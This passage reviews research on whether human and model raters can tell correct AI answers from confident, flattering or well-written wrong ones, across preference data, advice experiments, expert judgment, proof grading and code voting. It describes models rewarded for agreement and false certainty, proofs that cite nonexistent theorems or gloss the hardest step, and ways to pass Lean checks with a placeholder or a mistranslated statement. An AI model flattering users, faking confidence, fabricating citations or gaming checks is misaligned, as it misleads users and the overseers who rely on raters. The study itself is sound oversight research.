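Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. For factual claims, the preference is stronger when the claim is valid than when experts disagree about it, so part of the apparent preference for flattery is a preference for correct answers.

The exception is Chatbot Arena, where the margin was largest for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Its voters judge answers to their own questions, whereas the HH-RLHF crowd workers only imagined having written the requests. People may mind being corrected more when they are personally involved in the dispute. If so, users are worse raters than paid annotators for this kind of question, even though they know better what they wanted. But the datasets also contain different questions and models, which could explain the result instead.

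Neither of these analyses of preference data varied agreement experimentally. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes experiments in which people interacted with sycophantic models. Participants rated the sycophantic responses higher in quality, trusted the models more and considered them less biased.

### Human raters and model raters

People gave the ratings and votes in all of these studies, although models labeled the citations and the degree of agreement. Asking raters for their reasons would not reliably reveal which features had influenced them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of those trials, and some praised the content of the rejected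 answer. One had picked a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the "specific and accurate information" in a reply that called Lucifer a planet.

Model raters have some of the same weaknesses and some of their own. For example, they give way easily when someone disputes their verdict. Wu had 13 models choose between two answers, then put them under explicit social pressure to change their minds, and the median model gave in 91% of the time. Wu did not put people under the same pressure, so this effect is established only for models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that rubrics emphasizing values such as supportiveness or social harmony can lead a model judge to reward agreement, which training can then amplify.

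Reward models also tend to score longer answers higher, and this tendency need not come from the raters. Wu trained several reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing a random share of the crowd workers' choices. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16 with the original choices and 0.39 with half of them reversed, which leaves no information about what people preferred. Reward models seem to rely more on length when they can learn less from their data. That would be a particular problem in subjects where raters are mostly guessing.

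### When a cue carries information

People who know a subject can usually write about it fluently and at length, and they know where to find sources. If good answers tend to have these features, a rater who is short of time can reasonably use them as cues.

How much raters should trust a feature such as a citation depends on how often wrong answers have it too. Suppose that 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones cite a source. A citation then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 60/20, or 3. If half of all answers are correct, an answer with a citation has a 75% chance of being correct. Now suppose that 90% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones cite a source. A citation then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the chance is about 55%. If every answer has a citation, the chance is 50%, and citations no longer help raters tell correct answers from wrong ones. Raters who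 learned to trust citations in the first situation and trust them just as much in the second will be 75% confident in answers that are right about 55% of the time.

A cue stays informative as long as it is harder to attach to a wrong answer than to a correct one. A human author can often find a source for a true claim quickly, but to support a false one they have to search for longer or misquote something, at some risk to their reputation. An expensive cue is uninformative if it costs the same either way. A leather binding, for example, costs as much for a bad book as for a good one, so readers can't use it to judge the contents.

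A language model can write three confident paragraphs with headings and a friendly opening about as easily for a wrong answer as for a correct one. It can add an irrelevant citation almost as easily. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. It is still hard to produce a citation that really supports a false claim, but this helps readers only if they open the cited page and read it.

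Some cues do carry a little information about correctness. In another of Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, participants read ordinary explanations, written without instructions about tone or length, and placed more trust in the correct answer in 59–60% of pairs. That is better than chance but well below the 75–78% the researchers got from the probabilities the models had assigned to their own answers. Hosking and colleagues found that answers in more complex language contained fewer factual errors, but the crowd workers' reports of factual errors did not vary significantly with complexity. The workers were misled by tone and made no use of a cue that would have helped them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that raters rely on cues because the cues work.

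Developers could make confident wording informative again by tying it to the model's internal probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence. In those ratings, participants distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than they did with ordinary explanations. This held for all three models, but participants' own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

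Training a model on human approval would probably discourage it from expressing uncertainty. Participants trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure", and Hosking and colleagues' raters gave cautious answers the lowest marks for quality. A model rewarded by raters like these does better if it sounds sure about everything, including the questions it gets wrong.

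## What lets a rater catch an error

A confident wrong answer succeeds only if the rater can't check it or doesn't bother to. Psychologists have studied a version of this problem by asking whether a group will recognize a correct answer that one of its members has found. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, placed group tasks on a scale from problems whose answers someone can show to be correct, such as those in mathematics, to matters of judgment or taste, such as which of two posters looks better. Groups usually adopted the correct answer to a mathematical problem if even one member had it. Groups tend to follow the majority on matters of taste, where no member can prove the others wrong.

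Laughlin and Ellis called this property demonstrability and gave four requirements for it. The group must share a system of rules, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem with those rules. Members with the wrong answer must know enough to recognize the right one. A member with the right answer needs the ability, motivation and time to show it to the others.

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 can take a while by hand. Checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication, which anyone who has been to school can do. A rater has no similar way to check the claim that one poster is better than another.

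A rater is like a group member who hasn't solved the problem, except that the argument the rater reads may be for a wrong answer, and nobody else may be there to give the right one. Approval should track correctness best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it and the rater knows enough to check it. It should also help if outcomes soon show which answers were wrong, and if the rater has a reason to make the effort.

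Fok and Weld applied similar reasoning to AI advice in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). Many experiments had found that AI explanations did not help people decide when to rely on the AI. Fok and Weld argued that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Anyone can check a line drawn through a maze by following it to see whether it crosses a wall. But a reader without medical training usually can't test the claims in a paragraph on why a patient probably has one disease and not another. They added that for most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify. Their argument fits Cai and colleagues' finding that explanations mainly made model judges more lenient.

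### What people learn from outcomes

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much it helps people to find out whether advice was right. They wrote 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. The questions were tricky enough that students in a trial run got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. One concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and asked on which day it would be half as big as on day 10. (The answer is day 9.)

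Participants first answered all 30 questions and stated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor argued for the answer the researchers had assigned. Over the first four conversations, it was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, while others received no feedback.

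The table shows how often participants switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Average confidence beforehand | Advisor always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, model | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
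| 2, model | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, model | Yes | 95% | 67% | | 21% |
| 3, model | No | 95% | 38% | | 48% |
| 4, model | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | |
| 4, human | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | |

When participants got feedback, they relied less on a model that had been wrong. Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. In the second experiment, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The ten-point difference in the third experiment may be due to chance.

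In the third experiment, the last question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who had seen the model be right four times, 67% gave up a correct answer that they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of those whose model had the same record but who received no feedback. Feedback taught people how far to trust the model, which is a different skill from seeing what is wrong with a particular answer, so seeing a good record can make the next error harder to catch.

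Participants noticed some errors without feedback. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet those who had just resisted several false claims were no more suspicious of the model in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable. Even participants who reached that conclusion didn't always act on it. In the first experiment, people rated the always-wrong model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, and 61% of them then took its advice. Indecision partly explains this, since the researchers estimated that about 40% of people so unsure of their answers would have switched by chance.

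Trust in the models was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, participants who disagreed with GPT-5 in their first conversation adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisors. Most participants knew or guessed that GPT-5 was an AI system. A good record could do little to raise the 83% figure, and feedback mainly mattered by lowering trust after errors.

Few people outside an experiment get feedback this fast and clear. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice come late and depend on many other things, and that some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer. An annotator could judge such answers for years without learning which judgments were mistaken.

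### Confidence and the truth advantage

Jones and colleagues tested whether true claims were easier to argue for by pooling 677 conversations from all four experiments. In these conversations, the model disagreed with the participant and its record did not indicate whether it was right. The model succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. These are almost exactly the approval rates of the invented "easily misled" rater in the earlier table, and they give a d′ of about 0.3.

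The truth advantage depended heavily on how confident people were in their first answer. In the researchers' statistical model, it was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Confidence mattered mostly for people whose first answer was correct. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's chance of talking them out of that answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people whose first answer was wrong, the AI's chance of correcting them fell only from 83% to 77%.

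A plausible reason is that people who were confident and correct often knew why they were correct, and could use that knowledge against a bad argument. But confidence was a poor guide to knowledge on these questions. People were at least 90% confident in only 21% of first answers, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about one answer in nine was both confident and correct. People who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. People who reported enjoying effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, with the advisor's success about 4 points lower for each standard deviation higher on that scale.

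The advantage of true answers also depended on conversation. Some participants in the third experiment received only a one-line hint naming an answer, and true hints had no advantage over false ones, even among very confident people. In conversation, the models abandoned 8% of the false positions assigned to them and only one of 1,467 true ones. They conceded most often on the sourdough question, in 54% of the conversations where they were assigned the false answer. That answer was day 5, which anyone can refute by doubling. When Jones and colleagues excluded all conversations with concessions, the overall truth advantage shrank and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), but the effect of confidence remained.

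In the fourth experiment, human advisors persuaded 65% of participants when they argued for true answers and 33% when they argued for false ones. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%. The gap between true and false answers was smaller for GPT-5, though this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a wrong answer loses less of its persuasive power when a model defends it, which is a problem for human raters. People argued particularly badly for answers they thought were false, and this seems to be less of a handicap for models.

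As in many debate experiments, the advisors defended assigned answers, so the results may differ for errors that a model makes on its own. Most participants were students who earned nothing for correct answers, so they may not have tried very hard.

### Paying people to be right

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paid participants for accuracy in three of their five experiments, which had 3,132 participants in total. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the model would make something up, and it was wrong almost every time. The experiments therefore show what people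 do when the available advice is bad, but not how much AI advice helps or harms them on ordinary questions.

In the paid groups, participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
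|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the model almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, but unless people were paid, they were right less than half as often as people working alone. Some must therefore have abandoned correct answers, or ones they could have worked out, in favor of the model's suggestions. People with the model were also more confident. In the second experiment, without payment, their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people working alone.

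Payment helped somewhat. In the third experiment, it reduced the number of questions on which people consulted the model from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. In the fourth, it raised the share of correct answers among people who saw the model's advice from 7% to 14%. But even the paid groups declined to answer far less often than people who had no AI, and this lost them money. In the fourth experiment, paid participants with AI advice declined 7% of the questions and got 79% wrong, for an average loss of about 39 cents over the six questions. Without the advice, they would have lost about 4 cents.

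Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was bad. That seems too strong, since participants had no easy way to tell that it was bad, and someone with good experience of chatbots had some reason to rely on this one. Whether a model that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much remains untested. The researchers also didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers, although a still from the film would have settled most of the questions. The payments were small, and larger ones might have prompted more checking.

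### Time to check without expertise

A rater who doesn't know what an error would look like gains little from more effort. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions, each with two possible answers, in fields that few of them knew: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into or from Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, then read a response written by a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They estimated the probabilities again, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

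GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). After their research, participants favored the correct answer on 74%, so they would have done about as well by accepting everything the model wrote. This means they rejected about one correct answer for every error they caught.

Participants' own research made them surer of the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for correct ones, so the checking had some value. But many participants took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote that they had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". A beginner reads several pages that agree with parts of the answer and stops, not knowing which exception to a rule a specialist would look for.

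Half of the participants also received a list of six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its own answer. Fok and Weld's argument supports this kind of help, since it is meant to make the answer easier to verify. The group with the list favored the correct answer on 73% of the questions, which is not significantly different from the other group's 74%. Experts who reviewed the lists for the 12 wrong answers thought that only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a beginner toward the truth, and many would have taken a long time to answer. A critic that points to a specific mistake might help more.

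The study also shows roughly how long checking takes. Twenty minutes on each of 48 questions adds up to 16 hours per participant, or 80 minutes for each wrong answer in the set, including those that nobody caught. If the model had been wrong on 5% of the questions instead of 25%, checking would have taken almost seven hours per wrong answer. A rater has less reason to check any particular answer from a better model, although the errors that remain may be harder to find.

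Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a chatbot did better on a test of factual knowledge than either people or the chatbot alone. That looked like evidence that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. But participants who ended up with the correct answer had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who ended up wrong), so their success did not seem to come from long cross-examination. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people mostly answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. Hard questions could also have led to both longer conversations and more errors, so the message counts don't settle this. If they are right, the benefit should disappear as models improve, because there will be fewer questions that a person can answer and the model can't.

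### When experts disagree

Recchia and colleagues could ask specialists which answers were correct, but specialists are divided on some questions. One such question is which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, which Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied in *TASTE*. They needed to know how well experts agree in order to test whether AI models can judge proposals.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal got an overall score from 1 to 5 from four of them. They had 90 minutes for each batch of 15, or six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

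Before discussion, two researchers who had a preference between two proposals agreed on which was better 53% of the time (chance would be 50%). Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterward. Agreement reached 68% only when Baig and colleagues kept just the judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. They then kept only pairs that such a researcher had scored at least two points apart and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal as the first researcher's in an estimated 77% of these, based on the 85 pairs that allowed a comparison.

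Baig and colleagues call this 77% the accuracy of human experts, but it measures agreement with one researcher's opinion. Nobody carried out the research to see which proposal led to better results. Agreement and accuracy are related if one makes some assumptions. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers each pick it with probability q, independently of each other. They then agree with probability

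A = q² + (1 − q)²

If two equally accurate raters err independently on a two-way choice, 77% agreement corresponds to each being right about 87% of the time, and 53% agreement to about 62%. So raters who agree only slightly more often than chance can still have some skill. But researchers in a small field share teachers, fashions and blind spots, and shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy.

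The 77% also applies only to pairs on which at least one expert had a strong opinion. A developer who collected judgments on all the proposals would get a figure closer to the 53%. The best AI model in the test, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the selected pairs, and the others performed close to chance. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that.

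Recordings of the discussions show why the experts disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time, clearer writing or wider reading could remove most of those disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, which running the experiment could in principle resolve. In 21%, the experts gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, so they could agree on every fact and still disagree about which proposal was better.

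## Mathematics and code

Mathematics and programming should be the easiest subjects for raters to judge, because they can often check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. But this only helps if they check, and much of the approval data in these subjects comes from people who may have only read the answers.

### Votes on mathematical answers

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects visitors' votes between answers from two unnamed models. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 135,634 votes cast between April and July 2025. They used GPT-5.2 to pick out 2,773 mathematical prompts with a definite answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then separately judged whether each response was correct, and the team kept the 2,143 prompts on which their judgments matched.

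In 23% of these, about 490 prompts, one response was correct and the other wrong. Voters chose the correct one 74% of the time. If all the other votes went to the wrong one, d′ is about 0.9, a little below the invented lenient rater's 1.09. Some of those votes may have been ties, in which case voters discriminated somewhat better. Jung and colleagues noticed mistaken choices on problems with complicated formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. Many of these calculations take seconds on a calculator, so the voters who got them wrong probably hadn't used one.

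The two models that labeled the answers could have made the same mistake on some prompts. Leaving out the 630 prompts on which they disagreed probably also removed many of the harder problems, on which voters would likely do worse, so the 74% figure may overstate how well voters do.

Both responses were correct for 67% of the prompts, and voters picked a winner in 56% of those cases. They may have had good reasons, since one correct answer can be easier to follow than another. But voters also picked a winner in 79% of the cases where the prompt was only a greeting such as "hi there", so some choices were probably arbitrary. When both answers were correct, 50% of the winners were concise and 48% were elaborate.

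A reward model trained on the 2,143 prompts would receive about 800 choices between two correct answers and only about 365 in which a voter preferred a correct answer to a wrong one. It could learn to favor correct answers from the 365, but more than twice as many choices would teach it to favor qualities other than correctness. The vote ranking of models on mathematics also reflects more than correctness, since MiniMax-M1 came first in the votes and fourth in accuracy.

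On Mathematics Stack Exchange, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted, which gives another record of approval. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which answers askers had accepted. They used programs that checked things like whether the formulas were right, and written criteria that a language model applied, such as whether every inference was justified. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a measure ranks a random accepted answer above a random one that the asker did not accept, which is 0.5 for guessing. The correctness checks reached at most 0.55, and the written criteria reached 0.65 to 0.66.

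Askers may still care about correctness despite this result. If nearly all the answers on the forum are right, correctness can't explain which one the asker accepted. The programs may also have been poor at recognizing correct mathematics in ordinary prose. The most predictive written criteria included "airtight steps" and the absence of hidden assumptions. Askers seem to reward answers that look rigorous, which would serve them well if the people answering are usually competent.

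### Experts who grade proofs

A program can check a final answer against an answer key, but the keys are wrong surprisingly often. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, found errors in 42% of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult math questions. Epoch AI revised 135 of those problems and removed 12.

A proof is correct only if every step follows. A solution can reach a true conclusion through an invalid step, so someone has to read the proof, not just compare its last line with an answer key.

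Trained graders mostly agree on whether a proof is correct. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), graders marked model-generated proofs as correct or incorrect and gave written reasons. Their instructions specified how many omissions a correct proof could contain, and they could abstain if a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise. Graders agreed with each other about 90.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, each grader was right about 95% of the time. GPT-5 did almost as well as the human graders, at 89.3%.

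Graders agree less when they must decide how serious a flaw is. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and differed by at most one point 85% of the time.

Competition problems come with official solutions and marking schemes, but new research doesn't. The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own work but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's second round, in which four systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems. At least two specialists read each solution. The editors judged 5 to be essentially flawless and 12 to need only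 minor revisions, and they failed the other 22.

The referees repeatedly found that solutions were meticulous on routine steps but rushed the hardest one. Some appealed to "standard arguments" for the crucial point, or cited papers that did not contain the result. One solution quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it was supposed to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. Another misquoted a known result at the decisive step, giving a property as true everywhere when the result establishes it only "almost everywhere", a technical term that allows exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble finding that error.

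The quality of the writing was a poor guide to correctness. A solution on matroids, structures that generalize the idea of independence in algebra, was "generally lucid and readable" but lacked its most important step. A solution in topology was correct, although it was far too long and relied on a term it never defined. One referee called it the least like a mathematician's work.

According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), a human argument tends to have a "smell" that experienced mathematicians use to judge how far to trust it before they check the steps. This works because people with poor intuition usually also make superficial mistakes. If a model writes the easy parts carefully whether or not the hard part works, much of that connection is lost, and the smell of a proof should become less informative.

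First Proof can't show how often specialists approve flawed proofs, because it uses their verdicts as the ground truth. There are signs that these verdicts are fallible. The graders met for two days to do work that takes half a year or more for a typical proof, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. In the project's first round, experts disagreed about whether one of the apparently successful proofs was valid, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later used solutions from the second round as a test, but excluded one system's solutions and any on which the referees disagreed, which left 16 of about 30.

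Reading a wrong proof also takes up an expert's time, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the third round's scoring as making that burden part of the evaluation. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and declining a problem scored 0, so a bad enough proof could score worse than none. GPT-6 Astra got seven of the ten problems right and ProofCouncil got nine, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Siege, a system built on Claude Opus 5.5, got three right and declined five. Ordinary approval-based training doesn't reward declining in a comparable way, unless raters happen to like an honest refusal.

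### Models that grade proofs

Specialists are too scarce to grade every proof in training, so developers use models to grade them. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra that reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system writes many proofs, and versions of the same model then judge each one several times. The researchers tested different acceptance rules on 300 proofs, using scores from a jury of three other companies' models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) as the ground truth. GA, RL and SFT are three versions of Nemotron. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

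| Judging version and rule | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, all 8 judgments favorable | 77.2% | 31.6% | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| RL, all 8 | 35.8% | 12.4% | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| SFT, all 8 | 30.9% | 4.5% | 1.2 | +1.1 |
| RL and SFT, at least 12 of 16 | 69.1% | 25.4% | 1.2 | +0.1 |
| RL and SFT, all 16 | 18.7% | 1.1% | 1.4 | +1.6 |

GA accepted seven times as many wrong proofs as SFT, but its d′ was about the same. SFT was mostly just stricter, and rejected more than two thirds of the correct proofs. The margins of error are wide, so the small differences in d′ may mean nothing. Extreme strictness made sense for this system because accepting a wrong proof ended the search for a right one, while a rejected correct proof stayed in the pool and could still be improved or submitted.

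Unanimous judgments did not rule out serious errors. Of the 25 proofs favored in all 16 judgments, the jury gave 23 full marks and deducted one point from another for a formality. It gave the remaining proof no marks because a counterexample refuted its conclusion. All three versions of the model had given that proof full marks eight times out of eight. Collecting more judgments helps when judges make random mistakes, but not when they all make the same one.

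These figures measure agreement with other models. Checks by human experts also show that model graders accept many flawed proofs. *LemmaBench* (2026) tests models on lemmas from recent research, which are intermediate results that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem. Experts confirmed 67% to 83% of the proofs that a model judge had accepted, so between a sixth and a third were wrong. These are shares of the accepted proofs, not false-positive rates, and they depend partly on how many of all the proofs judged were correct.

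Model graders' mistakes follow some patterns. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) often treated a false central claim as a missing justification and gave partial credit for an invalid argument. It also made the most errors on solutions by o3, the model it was based on. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports abandoning cheaper graders because they were inaccurate or favored certain models' proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), smaller models trailed the best models by at most about 10% in accuracy but were up to 25% less consistent when judging the same proof repeatedly.

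Model graders can also mark answers by what the question asks for, even when the question is wrong. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes an algebra problem that asks for a proof of a false statement. Human evaluators gave the supposed proofs zero, while model judges rewarded them. Another problem asked for a proof that two conditions were equivalent, although only one implied the other. Some solvers noticed and gave a counterexample. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview called one solver's insight superior to the flawed problem, but deducted marks because the question had probably expected a proof. Raters who reward agreement with a user's mistaken belief make a similar error.

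*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with experts' scores at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, but it still recommends having humans check individual grades. When grades are averaged to rank models, overly generous and overly harsh ones cancel out. In training, each grade affects the model separately, so a generous grade for a flawed proof does harm even if another proof is graded too harshly.

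Mathematical work that passes one review can still contain errors that a better checker finds. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking system called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematical preprints that OpenAI had released after internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error, which invalidated the proof. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often OSVerify misses errors.

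### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that the checking program is kept small so that people can audit it. Persuasive writing has no effect on the result, and Lean rejects a proof that glosses over its hardest step.

This lets people trust proofs too long to check by hand. The four-color theorem holds that four colors are enough for any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. Mathematicians proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through the many cases, and in 2005 they completed a version that a proof checker could verify in full. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, followed in 2014 after more than a decade of work. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*,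 these proofs were controversial because they shifted trust from human readers to machines.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove a theorem about all objects with a certain property, but defines the property so badly that no object has it. The theorem is then trivially true, and Lean accepts the proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a case from kinetic theory in which human reviewers caught a formal statement that held only trivially.

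Such mismatches are common even when people are careful. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents 50 theorems from a leading journal, translated into Lean by hand and then reviewed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra later searched the translations for errors and found mistakes in 11 of them. In seven other cases, the journal paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The dataset paper also reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

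A file can also pass a careless check without containing a proof. Lean has a placeholder that tells it to assume a result without proof, and an audit cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on it. This problem is easier to detect than a wrong statement because a program can search for the placeholder.

In training, how safe the reward is depends on who writes the statement to be proved. If mathematicians supply the statement and have checked it, a model can earn the reward only by proving it. If the model translates an ordinary question into Lean and then proves its own translation, someone has to approve the translation. The model could then earn a reward for a valid proof of the wrong statement if its translation is persuasive but incorrect.

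A Lean check also doesn't show whether anyone understands the proof. First Proof's referees accepted one solution as complete but noted that it followed the known human argument "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined ten of the company's results and found no surviving substantive error. It adds that the formal checks cover the statements written in Lean, and that people have not independently reconstructed every informal proof. It describes confidence as building up through formal checking, human reconstruction, reuse by other researchers and public correction. A Lean check can be enough to decide whether a theorem is true, but the reader's approval remains the relevant evidence of whether an explanation is good.

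### Programs that voters can run

Code can be just as hard to judge by reading. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2024) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and found that 52% of the answers contained incorrect information. In a small study with programmers, participants overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 35% of the time, partly because the answers were comprehensive and well written. The error rate comes from an early version of ChatGPT and is weak evidence about current models. Programmers may still have trouble spotting errors, though, because participants tended to miss those they could find only by running code or consulting documentation.

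In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a voting site that makes running code easy. It shows the user two models' programs and their output, such as a working web page, a game or a chart. The user can click through the result, edit the code and run it again before voting. From more than 14,000 conversations, the team kept 4,731 votes in which the user had exchanged at least two messages with the models and the code had run. Two experts agreed with 80.4% and 86.0% of the votes they reviewed.

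This agreement is fairly high, but it doesn't show how much running the programs helped, because no comparable group voted after only reading the code. It also doesn't measure correctness, since an expert and a voter may agree that one game is more fun, or both may miss the same bug.

Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 model judges to predict each vote from the code alone, then from the code plus its output, including screenshots. The models could choose either program or a tie, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

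| Judge | Code only | Code and output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Including the output helped 13 of the 15 models. The gains were largest for diagrams and games, where a screenshot shows most of what matters, and smaller for problem-solving tasks. InternVL3-78B and a smaller model from the same family did worse with the output, so a judge can't always use the extra evidence it is given.

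### Tests and maintainers

A test suite runs a program many times and compares the results with the expected ones. It is faster and more thorough than a person trying the program by hand, and the model's explanation doesn't affect the results. But someone has to write the tests, and faulty tests can pass incorrect code or fail correct code.

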